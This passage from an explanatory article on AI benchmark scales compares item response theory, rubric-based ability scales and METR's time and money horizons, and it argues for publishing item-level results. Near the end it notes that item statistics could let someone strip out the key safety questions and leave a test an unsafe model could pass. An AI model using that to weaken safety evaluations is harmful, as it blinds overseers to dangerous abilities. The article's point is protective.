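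If the unit is sound, the index can support claims about the pace of progress that raw percentages can't. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed. In the real data, it found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in about April 2024, just under the twofold cut-off. Given the false-alarm rate, that result alone would be weak evidence of an acceleration, though METR's time horizons suggested a similar change in 2024.

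Ho and colleagues admit that the method fails the splitting test. Dividing one benchmark into two of similar difficulty practically doubles its weight. The extra weight can change a model's rating because models have different strengths, which a single number can't fully describe. Suppose a model's results on a coding benchmark imply a capability of 3 and its results on a vision benchmark imply 2. The fit will estimate its capability at about 2.5, or about 2.7 if someone splits the coding benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted, so splitting that benchmark would probably raise the model's rating.

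The capability estimates also change when new models are added to the data, because the program estimates capabilities and difficulties together. The difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the method can't determine how hard a benchmark is, and Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty.

### Rating what each item demands

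Another approach starts from the content of the items instead of the pattern of scores. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much of each ability an item demands. Eleven cover mental skills such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it requires. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above.

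GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. The researchers then tested 15 models and plotted each one's success rate against each demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of natural science. To keep other weaknesses from distorting this figure, the researchers used only the 3,785 items on which no other demand was higher than the demand for natural science knowledge.

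This scale handles changes in the mix of easy and hard items well. Llama got 62% of those items right. If a designer repeated each of the 699 hardest items 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40%, but the estimated ability would stay at 4.3. The curve depends only on the success rate at each difficulty level, which doesn't change when every item at that level is repeated the same number of times.

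Adding copies of items leaves a model's success rate at a level unchanged only when the copies have the same mix of right and wrong answers as the rest of the level. If a model solves two of the four items at some level, adding four copies of one it solved would raise its success rate there from 50% to 75%, and its estimated ability would rise too.

Zhou and colleagues also address one kind of splitting and merging. Ten simple additions, marked as one exercise that must be entirely right, are harder to pass than a single addition but need no better grasp of arithmetic. Their rubrics rate such an exercise low for quantitative reasoning and higher for the amount of work. The exercise is then left out of the estimate of reasoning ability, because it is rated higher on another demand than on reasoning. This works only if the rater recognises that the difficulty comes from length, which is much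 easier with a list of sums than with a long software project.

To test the ratings, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to estimate a model's chance of success on an item from that item's ratings. The program's score is how often it gave a higher chance to a randomly chosen item the model solved than to one the model failed, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had never seen, and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. Its training took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop's processor for the simple program.

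The drop to 0.75 matters because predicting results on a new benchmark is the main reason to want a general scale. Most of the drop came from the reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in their collection, including a shortage of very hard items. Even at level 5, the best models they tested, such as OpenAI's o1, succeeded fairly often, and the leading models of late 2026 are far stronger. The collection is also limited to text, and only about 300 of its items are useful for measuring social understanding.

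An advantage over item response theory is that each model's ability comes from its own results alone, so adding other models can't change it. The scale depends instead on the rubrics and the rater, so if a newer language model rated the same items more strictly, every model's ability would shift.

### Human time and money

A time horizon is measured in hours, which are the same length in any benchmark, but it leaves out what the model costs to run. Ord warns that METR's trend could mislead if costs grow faster than horizons, because part of the apparent progress would come from higher spending. Redwood Research is less concerned. It estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what people would cost, and that this share hasn't risen. If that is right, the models' cost could rise tenfold relative to human labour and still be less than a third of what people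 would cost.

METR (2026) proposed a measure in money, the expenditure horizon. It suits problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. Let $s_A(x)$ be the improvement an agent achieves by spending $x$ dollars, and $s_H(x)$ what people achieve with the same budget. Agents tend to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The horizon is the largest budget at which the agent still matches them:

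$$x^*=\sup\{x\ge 0 : s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}.$$

Suppose people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent gains 1% for $1,000 but then stops improving. With $1,000, people would have gained only 0.4%. They match the agent's 1% at $2,500, which is the agent's horizon.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. Two of the most active entrants told METR how much work their improvements took, which came to about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

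METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents that started from an already fast version of the program. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR rechecked them. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric...* The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the contest. Newer models were already available when METR published these results, so they are weak evidence about the best agents now.

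The dollar figures are only as accurate as the estimate of human costs. If people needed $5,000 for each 1%, the horizon in the invented example would double. METR expects the ratio between two models' horizons to be more stable. It also notes that the horizon becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small error then moves the crossing point a long way.

If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon doesn't exist. METR lists an alternative measure that still works in this case, which is what people spend to reach a target score divided by what the agent spends. An agent that reaches the target for $100 when people need $2,500 is 25 times cheaper. However, this ratio can depend on the target.

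### How the scales compare

None of these scales passes all four tests:

| Scale | Splitting | Clones | Difficulty | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage solved | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Item response theory, one ability | Fails without group effects | Fails without group effects | Passes if the formula fits | Passes only if item estimates stay fixed |
| Epoch index, 2025 method | Fails | Fails | Mostly passes | Fails, usually by a little |
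| General scales | Passes in simple cases | Passes if copies match the rest of the level | Passes | Passes |
| Time horizon | Passes only with a constant failure rate | Reduces the effect | Passes if the curve fits | Passes |
| Expenditure horizon | Passes | Passes for a single problem | Fails | Passes, with an exception |

The expenditure horizon does well on splitting and clones mainly because it measures one problem at a time. An evaluator who averaged it over ten problems would again have to decide what counts as one problem. The horizon fails on difficulty because it can change with the choice of problem or with a later starting point on the same problem. METR warns that agents will do worse from a starting point that earlier agents have improved, and this is the exception in the last column.

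Time and money horizons both need a human comparison, so they depend on which people the evaluator chooses. The four tests don't cover this dependence. Nash averaging and clone-robust weights address clones by reweighting an average, but they don't supply a unit.

The general scales do best in the table, but their passes depend on ratings by a language model, and their predictions were weakest on new benchmarks. The size of a gain is easier to interpret in time or money, as long as the claim is about work similar to what the evaluator measured.

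### Releasing the result for every item

Evaluators can't agree on one scale, but if they publish the result for each item, others can apply a different one. For example, a reader who has the 20 step results from the four invented projects, and knows which project each step belongs to, can calculate both the 90% for steps and the 50% for finished projects. The reader can also look for clones, calculate clustered standard errors or try other weights.

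Readers can combine step results into project results, but they can't recover the step results from project results alone. Evaluators should therefore save results at the most detailed level they grade, and label each with its task, task family and attempt. Ho and colleagues could not work from individual questions because many benchmarks don't release those results, and they see question-level data as a way to fix the splitting problem in their own method.

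*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing item-level data should be normal practice. The paper introduces OpenEval, a public archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items, all in one format.

One analysis in the paper covers 1,000 questions from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests. These questions are meant to measure simple deduction, such as inferring that Emily is afraid of mice because she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. They formed three clusters according to which animal was the right answer, so the scores partly reflect which animals a model tends to name. An average over all the questions would hide this.

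Another analysis suggests regrouping MMLU-Pro's questions by the kind of thinking they require. The main differences between models followed four kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and simple recall, more than the exam's subjects, so two physics questions could belong to different groups. An average over subjects may therefore balance the wrong categories. However, the names for the four groups came partly from GPT-5's reading of the questions.

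A single evaluator can release results with modest effort, because they already have the models' answers and only need to convert, check and upload them. Maintaining a shared archive takes much more effort.

Contamination is a more serious drawback. Once questions and answers are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make later scores too high. The paper argues that a public list also helps developers remove those questions from their training data and helps outsiders check whether they did. That helps only with developers who want to avoid the questions. The paper also accepts safeguards such as withholding some items, limiting access to approved researchers, or delaying release for a fixed period. A delay protects a benchmark only if evaluators have stopped relying on it by the time the items are released.

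Some items have to stay confidential for longer. They may contain a company's private documents or material that the benchmark's owner has no right to publish. In tests of dangerous abilities, a correct answer can be harmful. Ai2 warns that even statistics about the items carry some risk, because someone could use the statistics to find and remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a weaker test that an unsafe model could pass. Ai2 thinks the gain in transparency is worth this risk, partly because existing tools already make this possible.

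For confidential tests, an evaluator can publish each result with a code for the item and its group but without the question or the answer. Outsiders could still recalculate the score and its error bars with each group counted as one item. They couldn't check whether the answer key is right, and they could only guess from the pattern of results whether two items are really the same.
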